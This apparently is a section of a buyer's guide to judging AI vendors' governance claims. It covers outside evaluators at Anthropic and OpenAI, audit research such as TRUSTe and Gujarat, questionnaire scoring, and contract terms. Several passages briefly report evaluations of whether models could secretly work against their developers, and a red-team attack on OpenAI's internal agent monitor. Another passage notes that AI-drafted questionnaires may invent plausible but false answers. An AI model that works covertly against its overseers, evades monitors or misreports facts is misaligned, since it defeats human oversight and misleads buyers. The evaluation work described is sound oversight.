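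Later evidence supports METR's objection about speed. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's November report attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. But Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions, so research had sped up without AI replacing the researchers. METR also gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which is consistent with its doubts about the earlier survey.

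In the same investigation, METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, looked at other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic may read the evidence differently. In the statement ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish promised a company report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

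METR's review is about catastrophic risks, so a payroll customer can't use it to check whether payslips will be correct, but the same method works for risks of any size. If a vendor claims that none of its testers objected to a release, the buyer can ask for the exact question, the possible answers, and how many testers changed their answer after someone contacted them.

### Evaluators inside the company

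METR spent weeks on the February report and then had to rely on Anthropic to learn of any changes. An evaluator who stays on can notice changes without being told. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in his essay of September 12, 2026 to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has so far gone further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these redactions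 in public without revealing the redacted material. This is an improvement on the spring, when Anthropic could still have blocked a whole review.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six evaluators work apart from the rest of METR. Even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their work, which protects Anthropic's secrets but leaves fewer people to check the team's conclusions.

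Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consulting firm Accenture is a more awkward choice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

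According to Clubic, Anthropic's own requirements include financial independence. A buyer should give Accenture's findings less weight than METR's, although Accenture is a large firm with many other clients and may well do honest work. METR takes no payment from developers and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it depends less on a developer's goodwill than most evaluators do.

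OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16:

- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training in which the model learns from rewards.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
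- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Transluce's task comes closest to this report's question about evaluation tools, because Transluce will examine the tests themselves. However, it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

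thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. They are short, the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired make the same criticism. They may have a grievance, but the published terms largely bear them out.

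OpenAI has a fair reason to be careful, because evaluators who see its training methods may later work with its rivals. Narrow projects can also be useful. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. But a customer can't learn from these four projects whether OpenAI obeyed its own release threshold.

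When METR evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Buyers should look in any outside report for a note on who could change it.

### Which checks are binding

No customer can enforce either company's promise about evaluators. The White House accord of September 29 has the same weakness. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, and their companies are to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but NPR describes the accord's steps as voluntary.

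| Check, as of December 2026 | Binding? | Start | Will customers see the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR inside Anthropic | Voluntary for Anthropic, with agreements between the two | Announced October 15, 2026 | Yes, if METR publishes, with redactions |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Voluntary for OpenAI, with an agreement for each | Signed November 16, 2026 | Partly; Apollo plans two reports |
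| White House accord | No | Signed September 29, 2026 | Not guaranteed; a promise to hire an auditor isn't a promise to publish |

State law could make outside checks more dependable. California's SB 53 doesn't require large developers to hire outside evaluators, only to disclose their involvement.

Two other California bills from 2025 took different approaches. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-designated private bodies certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors from January 2027 and a way to report their misconduct. This could have made audits more trustworthy without requiring developers to be audited.

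Legislators often rewrite such bills, so a buyer should check the current text before accepting "state law will require an audit" as an answer about either of them or about Illinois SB 315. The vendor should be able to show that the bill has become law and applies to the vendor, and give the date of the first required audit. It should also know who chooses the auditor and who receives the report. If the report goes only to a regulator, the buyer may never see it.

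The accord and the two companies' promises cover only large model developers. A company that buys payroll software built on Claude may one day be able to read METR's findings about Anthropic, but METR will not examine how the payroll vendor reviews its own code. To check this, the buyer still needs the vendor's records, an hour's demonstration and, if the stakes justify the cost, its own assessor.

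## How well these checks separate real governance from assurance theatre

Most buyers will start with a written questionnaire, and many will go no further, so it matters how much vendors reveal in writing. The closest evidence comes from US local government. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that public bodies ask AI vendors to complete. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies (not the research organisation GovAI), publishes the form. The researchers, mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, read 39 completed sheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

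### What vendors wrote on 39 forms

Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose, with 16 of the 39 sheets getting the top mark. On training data, 22 sheets got the lowest mark and seven the highest. On performance, 21 sheets contained no results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. No sheet got the top mark for performance, which required the vendor to explain its test method as well as its results.

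Many answers sounded informative but left out what a buyer would need to know. One vendor said its data had been "collected with proprietary methods". Another claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which means little unless the buyer knows what the questions were and who marked the answers.

A third vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". That could describe a company where trained staff compare the results for different groups of residents and can withdraw the product, or one where someone just clicks "approve".

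### Why they said so little

Most of the reasons the vendors gave have nothing to do with bad governance. Anyone can request documents from a US public body under freedom-of-information laws, so vendors feared their answers would reach competitors. Some regarded their methods as their main advantage. Others had built their product on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it.

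The form also serves as an advertisement. The Coalition puts completed sheets in a searchable registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its sheet. The Coalition mainly checks sheets for completeness, not accuracy. Some buyers didn't want technical detail. One city finance specialist reported caring only about how the AI solves the problem.

A vague answer is weak evidence against a vendor, because a well-run company with a cautious lawyer may write the same sentence as a company with nothing to report. Kuehnert and colleagues do not claim that the vendors acted in good or bad faith, and they did not check whether the answers were true.

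The researchers argue that the form is still useful for starting a conversation. A privacy specialist at one agency described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers recommend following up on vague answers and adding trials, system tests or independent audits. They also advise the Coalition not to certify a product's quality based on its form alone.

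This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from interviews. Nobody measured whether agencies that talked more with their vendors learned more or bought better products. A friendly relationship could also make a buyer reluctant to press for an awkward record.

The results may not fully apply to a private company. The vendors answered voluntarily for government buyers, on a form that the public could often read. A bank can sign a confidentiality agreement, which removes much of a vendor's worry about competitors, and can make a contract depend on the answers, so it may well learn more than a city did. But these vendors had chosen to join a transparency scheme, so others might disclose even less. The scores also involve judgement, because the rubric was not designed for this form.

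### Why a good answer proves so little

An answer is evidence of good governance only if well-governed vendors are more likely to give it than badly governed ones. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = P(answer | well governed) / P(answer | badly governed)

To update its odds that a vendor is well governed, the buyer multiplies them by the ratio of well-governed to badly governed vendors' chances of giving the same response. Suppose the buyer starts at even odds, or 50%, and asks whether people review AI-written code. The vendor describes the process clearly and confidently. If 95% of well-governed vendors and 80% of badly governed ones would give such an answer, the ratio is about 1.2, and the buyer's confidence should rise only to 54%. If the vendor instead produces a record that 70% of well-governed vendors and 10% of badly governed ones could produce, the ratio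 is 7, and confidence should rise to 88%.

| Evidence | Well-governed vendors who could supply it | Badly governed vendors who could supply it | Confidence if the vendor supplies it | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good written answer | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| A dated record | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI vendors, but similar numbers would give the same pattern. Nearly every vendor can give a good written answer, so a buyer learns almost nothing from receiving one, while a failure to give one is a serious warning. Written questions can therefore identify the worst vendors with little effort, but they don't help much in choosing among the rest.

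Sending more questions helps less than it seems to. If ten good answers were independent, they would raise confidence from 50% to 85%, and it would take more than eleven to equal the one record. But one person in the sales department may have written all ten, in which case the later answers are mostly further evidence of that person's writing skill and add little about the vendor's governance.

The starting odds matter too. A buyer who believes only one vendor in five is well governed should be 64% confident after seeing the record, not 88%.

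### Trust seals on websites

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) measured the ratio in a field outside AI, website certification. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from a private organisation that had certified their practices. The paper compared these seals with the results of automated safety tests on about half a million sites, which looked for problems such as spyware and floods of junk mail.

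TRUSTe ran the best-known scheme. Of the sites with its privacy seal, 5.4% failed the safety tests, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Seeing the seal should have slightly lowered a visitor's confidence in the site, from 97.5% to 94.6%.

Edelman explains this as adverse selection, in which companies that customers have reason to distrust gain the most from a seal and will apply for one if it is easy to get. TRUSTe relied heavily on applicants' own assessments and charged fees to the companies it certified. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

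TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful one had to change something first. That shows that TRUSTe did some work, but not that it turned away the right applicants. A better objection is that TRUSTe certified how sites handled privacy, which the safety tests didn't measure. A site could follow its privacy policy while sending hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of honesty. Buyers can make the same mistake with a SOC 2 report that covers only security. Edelman sat on the advisory board of SiteAdvisor, the company that ran the safety tests.

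A rival scheme, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites failed the tests. This is weak evidence that stricter checks work, because a random group of 287 uncertified sites would have three or fewer failures about 7% of the time. Edelman reports that the result held when he accounted for the sites' complexity. However, strict checking was slow, and BBBOnLine later closed the scheme to new applicants.

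### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides much stronger evidence, because it changed the auditors' incentives and measured the effects. Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor could lose its licence for an inaccurate report, and no audit firm could examine the same plant for more than three years in a row. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, and at most plants the measurements would have cost more than that, so some auditors probably never took all the readings.

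Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
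- They sent a technical agency, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their reports.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new one, such false reports fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest people. The plants then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

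Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though weaker evidence suggests the accuracy payments helped. They also caution that other industries may respond differently. One important difference is that an inspector can return to a chimney two weeks later and measure the smoke again, but nobody can easily measure how carefully an engineer read some code in March.

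A buyer can ask how much the vendor's auditor charged and how many hours it worked, because a very cheap audit may have involved very little checking. The buyer can also repeat a small part of the vendor's own test.

The Gujarat auditors' false readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. A buyer can look for the same pattern in a vendor's test results. Suppose a payroll vendor holds back any update with more than 12 wrong payslips in 2,000. If its updates average ten errors, most results should fall between about 4 and 16. Ten releases in a row with 11 or 12 errors would be almost impossible by chance, and the vendor would have to explain them.

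### The allegations against Delve

Delve is a US start-up whose software helps companies collect the evidence they need for security certificates. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous accuser's claim that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. The accuser also claims that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without properly testing them. The original post, DeepDelver's *Delve*, also alleges that Delve hosted trust pages listing security measures that nobody had put in place.

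Delve denies this. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor" and said the posts mixed invented claims with material taken out of context. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its programme, which one founder described as "parting ways". A news report carried by Infinity Compliance says Delve will continue to operate and has offered its customers free new audits and security tests from April 2026. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) still described the claims as allegations on May 21, and they appear to remain unproven.

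A buyer doesn't need to decide who is right, because in either case the buyer can phone the audit firm to confirm that it issued the report, then pick one control and ask to see the evidence behind it. If the allegations are true, some of Delve's customers may have believed in good faith that they had passed a real audit, so a vendor can take part in assurance theatre without knowing it. Even if the allegations are false, a buyer couldn't have known that from the certificate alone. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face legal or regulatory consequences.

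### Decoupling and ritual

Sociologists call the gap between what an organisation announces and what it does "decoupling". In a 2012 review, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish policy-practice decoupling, in which staff don't follow a policy, from means-ends decoupling, in which they follow it but it does little to achieve its goal.

Suppose a payroll vendor requires a person to complete a 40-item checklist for every AI-written change. If engineers skip the checklist, that is policy-practice decoupling, and the approval log will probably show it. Means-ends decoupling occurs when they complete every item but still miss most of the faults, and the log will look perfect. To detect this, the buyer needs a measure of results, such as the share of planted faults that the reviewers caught. Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling becomes more common as outsiders monitor organisations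 more closely. If so, buyers who demand more logs will not necessarily get fewer faults.

A gap between policy and practice isn't always a sham. A company may adopt a rule before it has the staff to follow it, and an engineer who wants more time for review can then point to the rule. A vendor that applied its review policy to 40% of high-risk changes in January and 80% in June still has a gap, but it is making progress. The buyer should therefore ask for this percentage at two dates before concluding that a policy is empty.

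In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that audits often examine an organisation's system of controls rather than its work. The organisation learns to produce paperwork that auditors can check, and everyone feels reassured once they have checked it. A SOC 2 auditor who checks that code changes were approved, but not how carefully anyone read the code, fits this description.

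The Gujarat experiment is good evidence against any claim that audits can only be rituals, because auditors reported more truthfully and factories polluted less when the auditors' incentives changed. Power's account is also hard to test, since someone who accepts it can treat any clean audit as another ritual. But the Gujarat auditors had something physical to measure, which a reviewer of AI-generated work usually doesn't. Power's criticism therefore applies more to audits of a vendor's procedures than to tests of what those procedures achieve.

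### The marks of a discriminating question

A question is more useful the harder it is for badly governed vendors to give the same answer as well-governed ones. Five features make this harder, and comparing questions with and without them is the easiest way to see why.

| Mark | Why it helps | A question without it | A question with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly to fake | The vendor must do the work or commit fraud | "Do people approve changes to your tests?" | "Can you open your system and show us who approved the last ten?" |
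| About past events | Anyone can promise to behave well in future | "How would you handle a reviewer's objection?" | "What happened the last time a reviewer objected?" |
| Specific | A general answer fits any company | "How do you check AI-labelled data?" | "How many labels did people check in October, and how many were wrong?" |
| Checkable | A false answer carries a risk | "Do outside experts test your product?" | "Which of them may we phone?" |
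| Able to yield an unwelcome answer | If every answer sounds good, every vendor will sound good | "How does human review improve your product?" | "Which serious faults did human review miss this year?" |

Few questions have all five marks, though the one about when a threshold last delayed a release comes close. The marks also help a buyer follow up on a vague answer. A buyer who hears "mandatory human review" can ask, "Who did the last review for bias, what did they reject, and can we see the record?"

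Of the five checks, buyers most often neglect whether a question allows an unwelcome answer, perhaps because asking such a question feels impolite. Buyers can test this by writing down, before they send the question, an answer that would count against the vendor. If they can't think of one that a vendor might plausibly give, the question is not worth sending.

A question can also be too demanding. Suppose only 20% of well-governed vendors and 2% of badly governed ones could produce a full seeded-defect test. The likelihood ratio is 10, so having the results is strong evidence of good governance. But if a buyer starts out thinking a vendor is 50% likely to be well governed, missing results lower that only to about 45%, because most good vendors don't have them either. A buyer that rejected every vendor without such a test would lose four-fifths of the good ones, and probably most of the small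 ones. Buyers should give credit for the test results and look for other evidence when they are missing.

Buyers' reactions also influence future answers. If a vendor admits that its reviewers missed three serious faults, and the buyer gives the contract to a competitor that admits none, both companies will learn not to disclose faults. The buyer should mark a vendor down for what the faults reveal, such as all three having the same cause, and not for having found them. Kuehnert and colleagues' interview about the vendor that felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer is modest evidence that the buyer's tone affects how vendors answer.

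### What happens when a question becomes standard

Any question loses some of its value once every buyer asks it. Vendors keep libraries of approved answers, consultants sell templates, and badly governed companies learn what well-governed ones say. The history of TRUSTe's seal is consistent with this. Good companies gave the seal its reputation, and worse companies could then buy certification and benefit from that reputation. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, but by January 2006, 3.4% of 1,554 certified sites were. The early figures are rough because he judged the older members by their later behaviour.

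Records could also become weaker evidence of good governance. If the share of badly governed vendors that can produce a convincing approval log rises from 10% to 40%, seeing one would raise a buyer's confidence that a vendor is well governed from 50% to only 64%, instead of 88%.

Vendors' adaptation to standard questions can also do some good. If enough customers ask for the results of a seeded-defect test, some vendors will start running one, and their reviewers may improve. The plants in Gujarat could reliably get a good report only by polluting less, so many of them did. A standard question does little harm if the easiest way to get a good answer is to do the work. "Do you have a policy?" is a bad question because writing a policy is so much easier than doing the work.

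The buyer can keep its questions public and make its checks unpredictable. A vendor may know that the buyer will ask for release decisions, but it shouldn't know which ones. The Gujarat auditors knew that about one in five of their readings would be checked on a second visit, but they didn't know which. If five of a vendor's 30 answers are false and the buyer asks for proof of six chosen at random, it has a 70% chance of picking at least one false answer. Checking six answers properly is likely to take less time than reading all 30 closely, and it is much more useful.

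### When an AI fills in the questionnaire

Vendors can already buy software that drafts answers to questionnaires from their policies and earlier responses. Even a company with no governance process can now describe an excellent one, so buyers learn little from how well an answer is written. If 99% of well-governed vendors and 98% of badly governed ones can send a polished answer, receiving one raises a buyer's confidence that the vendor is well governed from 50% to just over 50%.

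An AI that answers from policy documents will describe the policy, even if engineers stopped following it in April and nobody recorded the change. A busy employee might have mentioned the change, or at least hesitated. The AI may also fill gaps with plausible guesses, so a vendor can send a false answer without anyone deciding to lie.

The reliability of a completed questionnaire depends on whether someone who knows the work has checked it, so it would be a mistake to reject one simply because an AI drafted it. Salespeople also copy old answers without checking them, and a draft that an engineer has corrected may be more accurate than one a salesperson wrote from memory. The buyer can ask the vendor to name the person who checked each important answer, then phone one or two of them and ask the question again.

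Buyers can also include a question that doesn't apply. For example, they could ask an application vendor that trains no models how it reviews its pre-training data, the text a model first learns from. The right answer is that it has none. If the vendor describes rigorous data reviews instead, probably nobody read the answers before sending them.

AI also makes records easier to forge. An AI agent might now invent a month of convincing approvals in minutes. Forgery is still fraud, which will deter most vendors, but the effort it takes no longer offers much protection. So the buyer should prefer to see a record on a shared screen, in the system that created it, and to choose which entries to open.

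Many buyers will use AI to read the answers too, since a large company may have hundreds of suppliers. It is reasonable to use AI to find missing answers and contradictions, such as a vendor reporting 150 reviewers on one page and only 90 employees on another. But AI is a poor judge of how convincing an answer is, because it can favour text written by the same model. A vendor might score well merely because it used the same model as the buyer.

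## Turning the answers into a decision and a contract

After reading the vendor's answers, the buyer must decide whether to buy, for which uses and on what terms. For example, a hypothetical insurer handles 40,000 home-insurance claims a year and wants an assistant that summarises each claim and recommends paying or refusing it. The vendor has 60 employees, and its product runs on another company's model. The insurer expects to save 20 minutes per claim. At $50 an hour, that is about $667,000 a year, or $367,000 after the $300,000 annual licence fee.

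A wrong refusal could leave a family unable to repair its house, so the insurer asked the full set of questions.

### Scoring the evidence

The insurer scores the vendor from 0 to 3 on each of the four subjects. No answer gets 0, a statement or policy gets 1, records that the insurer selected get 2, and a check by an independent outsider gets 3. The scores are for evidence of *acceptable* practice, so a vendor that proves nobody reads its code also gets 0.

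| Subject | What the vendor supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A month's approval log, from which the insurer picked 20 changes to discuss with their approvers | 2 |
| Evaluator independence | A policy that a model from another family grades the tests, but no record of which model graded the last release | 1 |
| Renewed-review triggers | A report by an assessor hired by a bank, who confirmed that the vendor retested after each of its last five model changes | 3 |
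| Release thresholds | A written limit on wrong coverage decisions, but no signed release decision | 1 |

The insurer has seen only a policy on two subjects. The 3 for triggers doesn't make up for that, even though it raises the average to 1.75, close to the 2 the insurer might want. If the grader shares the model's mistakes, the test will miss them however reliably the vendor repeats it.

A higher pass mark wouldn't solve the problem. Four scores can average 2 or more in 66 ways, and 50 of those include at least one score below 2. Averaging also assumes that the step from 0 to 1 is worth as much as the step from 2 to 3, which nobody has shown.

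The insurer therefore sets a minimum for each subject before it reads any answers, so that it isn't tempted to choose minimums that its favourite vendor meets. It requires at least 1 on every subject for summaries, which a claims handler reads next to the original documents, and at least 2 for recommendations. The vendor passes for summaries but falls short on two subjects for recommendations.

These scores cover only the vendor's work. The insurer has a system card and some outside reviews covering the model developer's work, and it separately records the questions these documents don't answer.

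### Dealing with the two shortfalls

Asking for more evidence makes sense when the vendor probably does the work but hasn't shown it. The insurer picks five past releases and asks for the signed decisions. The vendor finds all five, including the one for a June release that it delayed for six days because 31 of 1,000 test claims had the wrong coverage decision, above its limit of 20. After a week's wait, the insurer raises the score for thresholds to 2. The insurer should set a deadline for such requests, since staff may start using a trial version on real claims while they wait.

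The vendor never recorded which model did the grading, so more questions won't establish whether the evaluator was independent. The insurer can add its own control by having its claims handlers grade the assistant's answers on 300 past claims before each new version goes live. At ten minutes per claim, this takes 50 hours per version, or $10,000 a year for four versions. The control doesn't depend on the vendor's honesty, and it tests the assistant on the kind of claims the insurer handles. But even if the handlers find no serious errors in the 300 claims, the true rate of serious errors could be about 1%, or 400 claims a year.

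The insurer therefore also limits what the assistant may do. It may recommend payment but not refusal, since a wrong payment costs the insurer money while a wrong refusal hurts a customer. About 4,000 claims a year that the assistant would refuse go to a handler, who decides without its help. If the queue held only these claims, handlers would soon realise that the assistant would have refused them, so the insurer mixes in 1,000 claims that the assistant would have paid.

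Losing the 20-minute saving on 5,000 claims costs about $83,000. With the $10,000 for testing, the expected benefit falls from $367,000 to about $273,000, so the purchase is still worthwhile. The main danger of a narrower use is that the insurer will expand it again. After a storm brings in 3,000 claims in a week, somebody will want to switch on the refusal recommendations. The vendor should disable them in the insurer's account so that the limit doesn't depend on staff remembering a rule.

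A buyer should refuse to buy if a mistake would do irreparable harm and the buyer has no way to catch it, or if the vendor has knowingly given a false answer, which casts doubt on all its others. But refusing can also do harm. If an insurer's claims handlers wrongly reject 2% of valid claims when working alone, and a trial suggests that the assistant would help them cut this to 1%, refusing to buy it would probably leave more customers with wrongly rejected claims. The insurer should measure its own error rate before it requires a lower one from the vendor.

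### Putting the answers into the contract

The answers can stop being true the day after the insurer signs. It asks the vendor to agree to these terms:

- **Model changes:** the vendor names the model, the version and the platform it runs on, and gives 60 days' notice before changing any of them.
- **Pinned version:** the insurer can keep the old version for 30 days after the new one becomes available, unless the developer withdraws it sooner.
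- **Safety framework:** the vendor reports any change to its own release thresholds within ten working days, and any change to the developer's framework within ten working days of its publication.
- **Incidents:** within 72 hours of discovering a fault that may have affected the insurer's claims, the vendor reports it and lists those claims.
- **Outside reviews:** the vendor supplies a summary of each one, and says who paid for it and who could change it.
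- **True answers:** the vendor warrants that the attached answers are true on the day of signing, and corrects any that stop being true within 14 days.
- **Suspension and exit:** the insurer can stop using and paying for the assistant while a serious fault remains, and can leave without penalty after 30 days or if a new version fails its test.

National Law Review's *Contract Architecture* (2026) similarly recommends defining the model, its versions and its update mechanisms, and tying quality promises to measurable standards. The contract should also define "serious fault" with a numerical threshold, such as a wrong recommendation on more than 1% of claims in a week.

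The notice period affects how often the model changes. According to endoflife.date, which tracks software releases, OpenAI released GPT‑6.1 Sol on September 29, 2026 and GPT‑6.2 Sol on November 17, seven weeks later. A vendor that must give 60 days' notice can't adopt every release as it appears. Less frequent change suits an insurer that spends 50 hours testing each version, but the vendor needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

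If the vendor will agree to only two of these terms, the insurer should probably choose the warranty and the right to leave, because notice of a bad change is of little use to a customer that has to keep paying for the product.

### What the developers' standard terms offer

The vendor can safely promise only what it controls or what the developer has promised it. The table compares what the insurer wants with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 edition of the OpenAI Services Agreement, and each company's published policy on retiring models.

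| Term | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a model retires | At least six months for most generally available models, under a published policy | At least 60 days, under a published policy |
| Notice of other changes | If an update materially reduces what the service can do | No promise in the main terms |
| Notice of a changed safety framework | None | None in the main terms |
| Outside reviews | Security audit reports, once a year on request | No promise in the main terms |
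| Warranty about the service | It will match its documentation in all material respects | None; the customer takes it "as is" |
| Customer's right to leave | Within five business days of notice that an update has reduced the service, or after an uncorrected material breach | At any time |
| Usual limit on damages | The past 12 months' payments | The past 12 months' fees |

OpenAI has since replaced that edition. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes the version dated January 1, 2026, which keeps the five-day exit right and still excludes indirect losses. Five days is very little time to find out whether an update has damaged a product.

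Neither company warrants that its answers about human review or evaluation tools are true. Both agreements also replace all earlier understandings, so a salesperson's earlier answer isn't part of the contract unless someone writes it in. A buyer dealing directly with OpenAI can't do this through its own purchase order, because the 2025 agreement voids any terms in it. The buyer needs a signed order form, which ranks above the rest of the agreement and is largely protected from later updates. However, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that they prevail over the customer's agreement in a conflict, so the order form should say that the negotiated clause prevails over them.

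A published policy on retiring models is also weaker than a contract. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT‑4o and GPT‑4.1 would leave its API on January 14, 2027, giving three months' notice rather than six. It listed no reason next to those dates, and a customer on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". OpenAI may have had a good reason or may regard these models as exceptions, but a vendor that had planned on six months lost half its time to test a replacement.

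When and how a model is retired also depends on the platform that sells it. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models, retired the August 2024 version of GPT‑4o on March 31, 2026, more than nine months before OpenAI's shutdown date. It automatically moved customers on its standard service to GPT‑5.1. A customer can turn off such upgrades, but then its product stops working on the retirement date.

Microsoft's policy has advantages. Microsoft keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of generally available models fixed, sets a retirement date 18 months after launch, and sends a reminder at least 60 days before that date. It can still retire a model early over a security or compliance problem, and it grants no extensions. Google Cloud also releases most stable models with a retirement date, but the date can change. In September 2026, it postponed one image model's retirement from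 October 2, 2026 to March 15, 2027, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* tells customers on cloud platforms to check which dates apply to them. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor which platform it uses and who tracks the retirement dates.

### How much the vendor can afford to promise

National Law Review advises customers to make a vendor responsible for everything its subcontractors do. This is a sensible opening position, but a small vendor has reason to resist it. If the vendor paid the developer $400,000 last year and a fault in the model costs ten insurance customers $1 million each, the vendor could in most cases recover at most $400,000 of that $10 million. It might recover nothing, because the developers also exclude indirect losses and Anthropic promises no particular accuracy.

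Even if the vendor accepts unlimited liability, it could go bankrupt before it pays all its customers' claims. The insurer gains more from rights to early notice, suspension and exit, and from requiring the vendor to carry liability insurance.

Agents make this harder. The Observer article on procurement reports that vendors increasingly exclude AI-related harms from their liability in contracts for agents. OpenAI's service terms make customers responsible for overseeing its agentic features and for what those features do. If the insurer had let the assistant send payments itself, it would have needed to settle in writing who bears the loss from a wrong payment.

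### When an answer turns out to be false

Broadly, a false answer can be a breach of warranty, a misrepresentation or both, but the rules differ between countries and US states, so the insurer needs local legal advice.

If the contract includes a warranty, the vendor's honest belief in its answer is normally no defence. The warranted answer must be specific enough to be false, such as "a person reads every change to the coverage rules" rather than "we take human review seriously", which a vendor could hardly breach. The insurer would also have difficulty proving its loss. If people read only 60% of those changes, it would have to trace a wrong refusal to a change nobody read. The contract can avoid that problem by letting the insurer leave and recover unused fees whenever a warranted answer proves false.

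Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that helped persuade the other side to sign. A court may cancel the contract, award damages or both. The buyer has to show that it relied on the statement, so it should keep its dated score sheet as evidence. Clauses that limit damages or replace earlier statements may defeat a claim over an honest mistake, but they rarely protect a vendor that lied.

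In the English case *BSkyB v HP Enterprise Services* (2010), a supplier bidding to build a broadcaster's customer-service system had claimed that it had properly analysed how long the work would take. The judge found that it had not, and that the manager responsible knew this. The contract limited damages to £30 million, but the limit didn't apply to fraud, and the supplier eventually paid £318 million. Answers to an AI questionnaire are similar claims about how a supplier has done its own work. But the contract dated from 2000, so the broadcaster waited about ten years for the money.

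The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also act against deceptive claims about AI. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial-recognition software, advertised its product as trained on millions of faces when it had used images of only about 100,000 people. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claim of zero racial or gender bias. IntelliVision settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC's order became final in January 2025. It forbids such misrepresentations and requires the company to support claims about accuracy and bias with reliable testing, but it imposed no fine.

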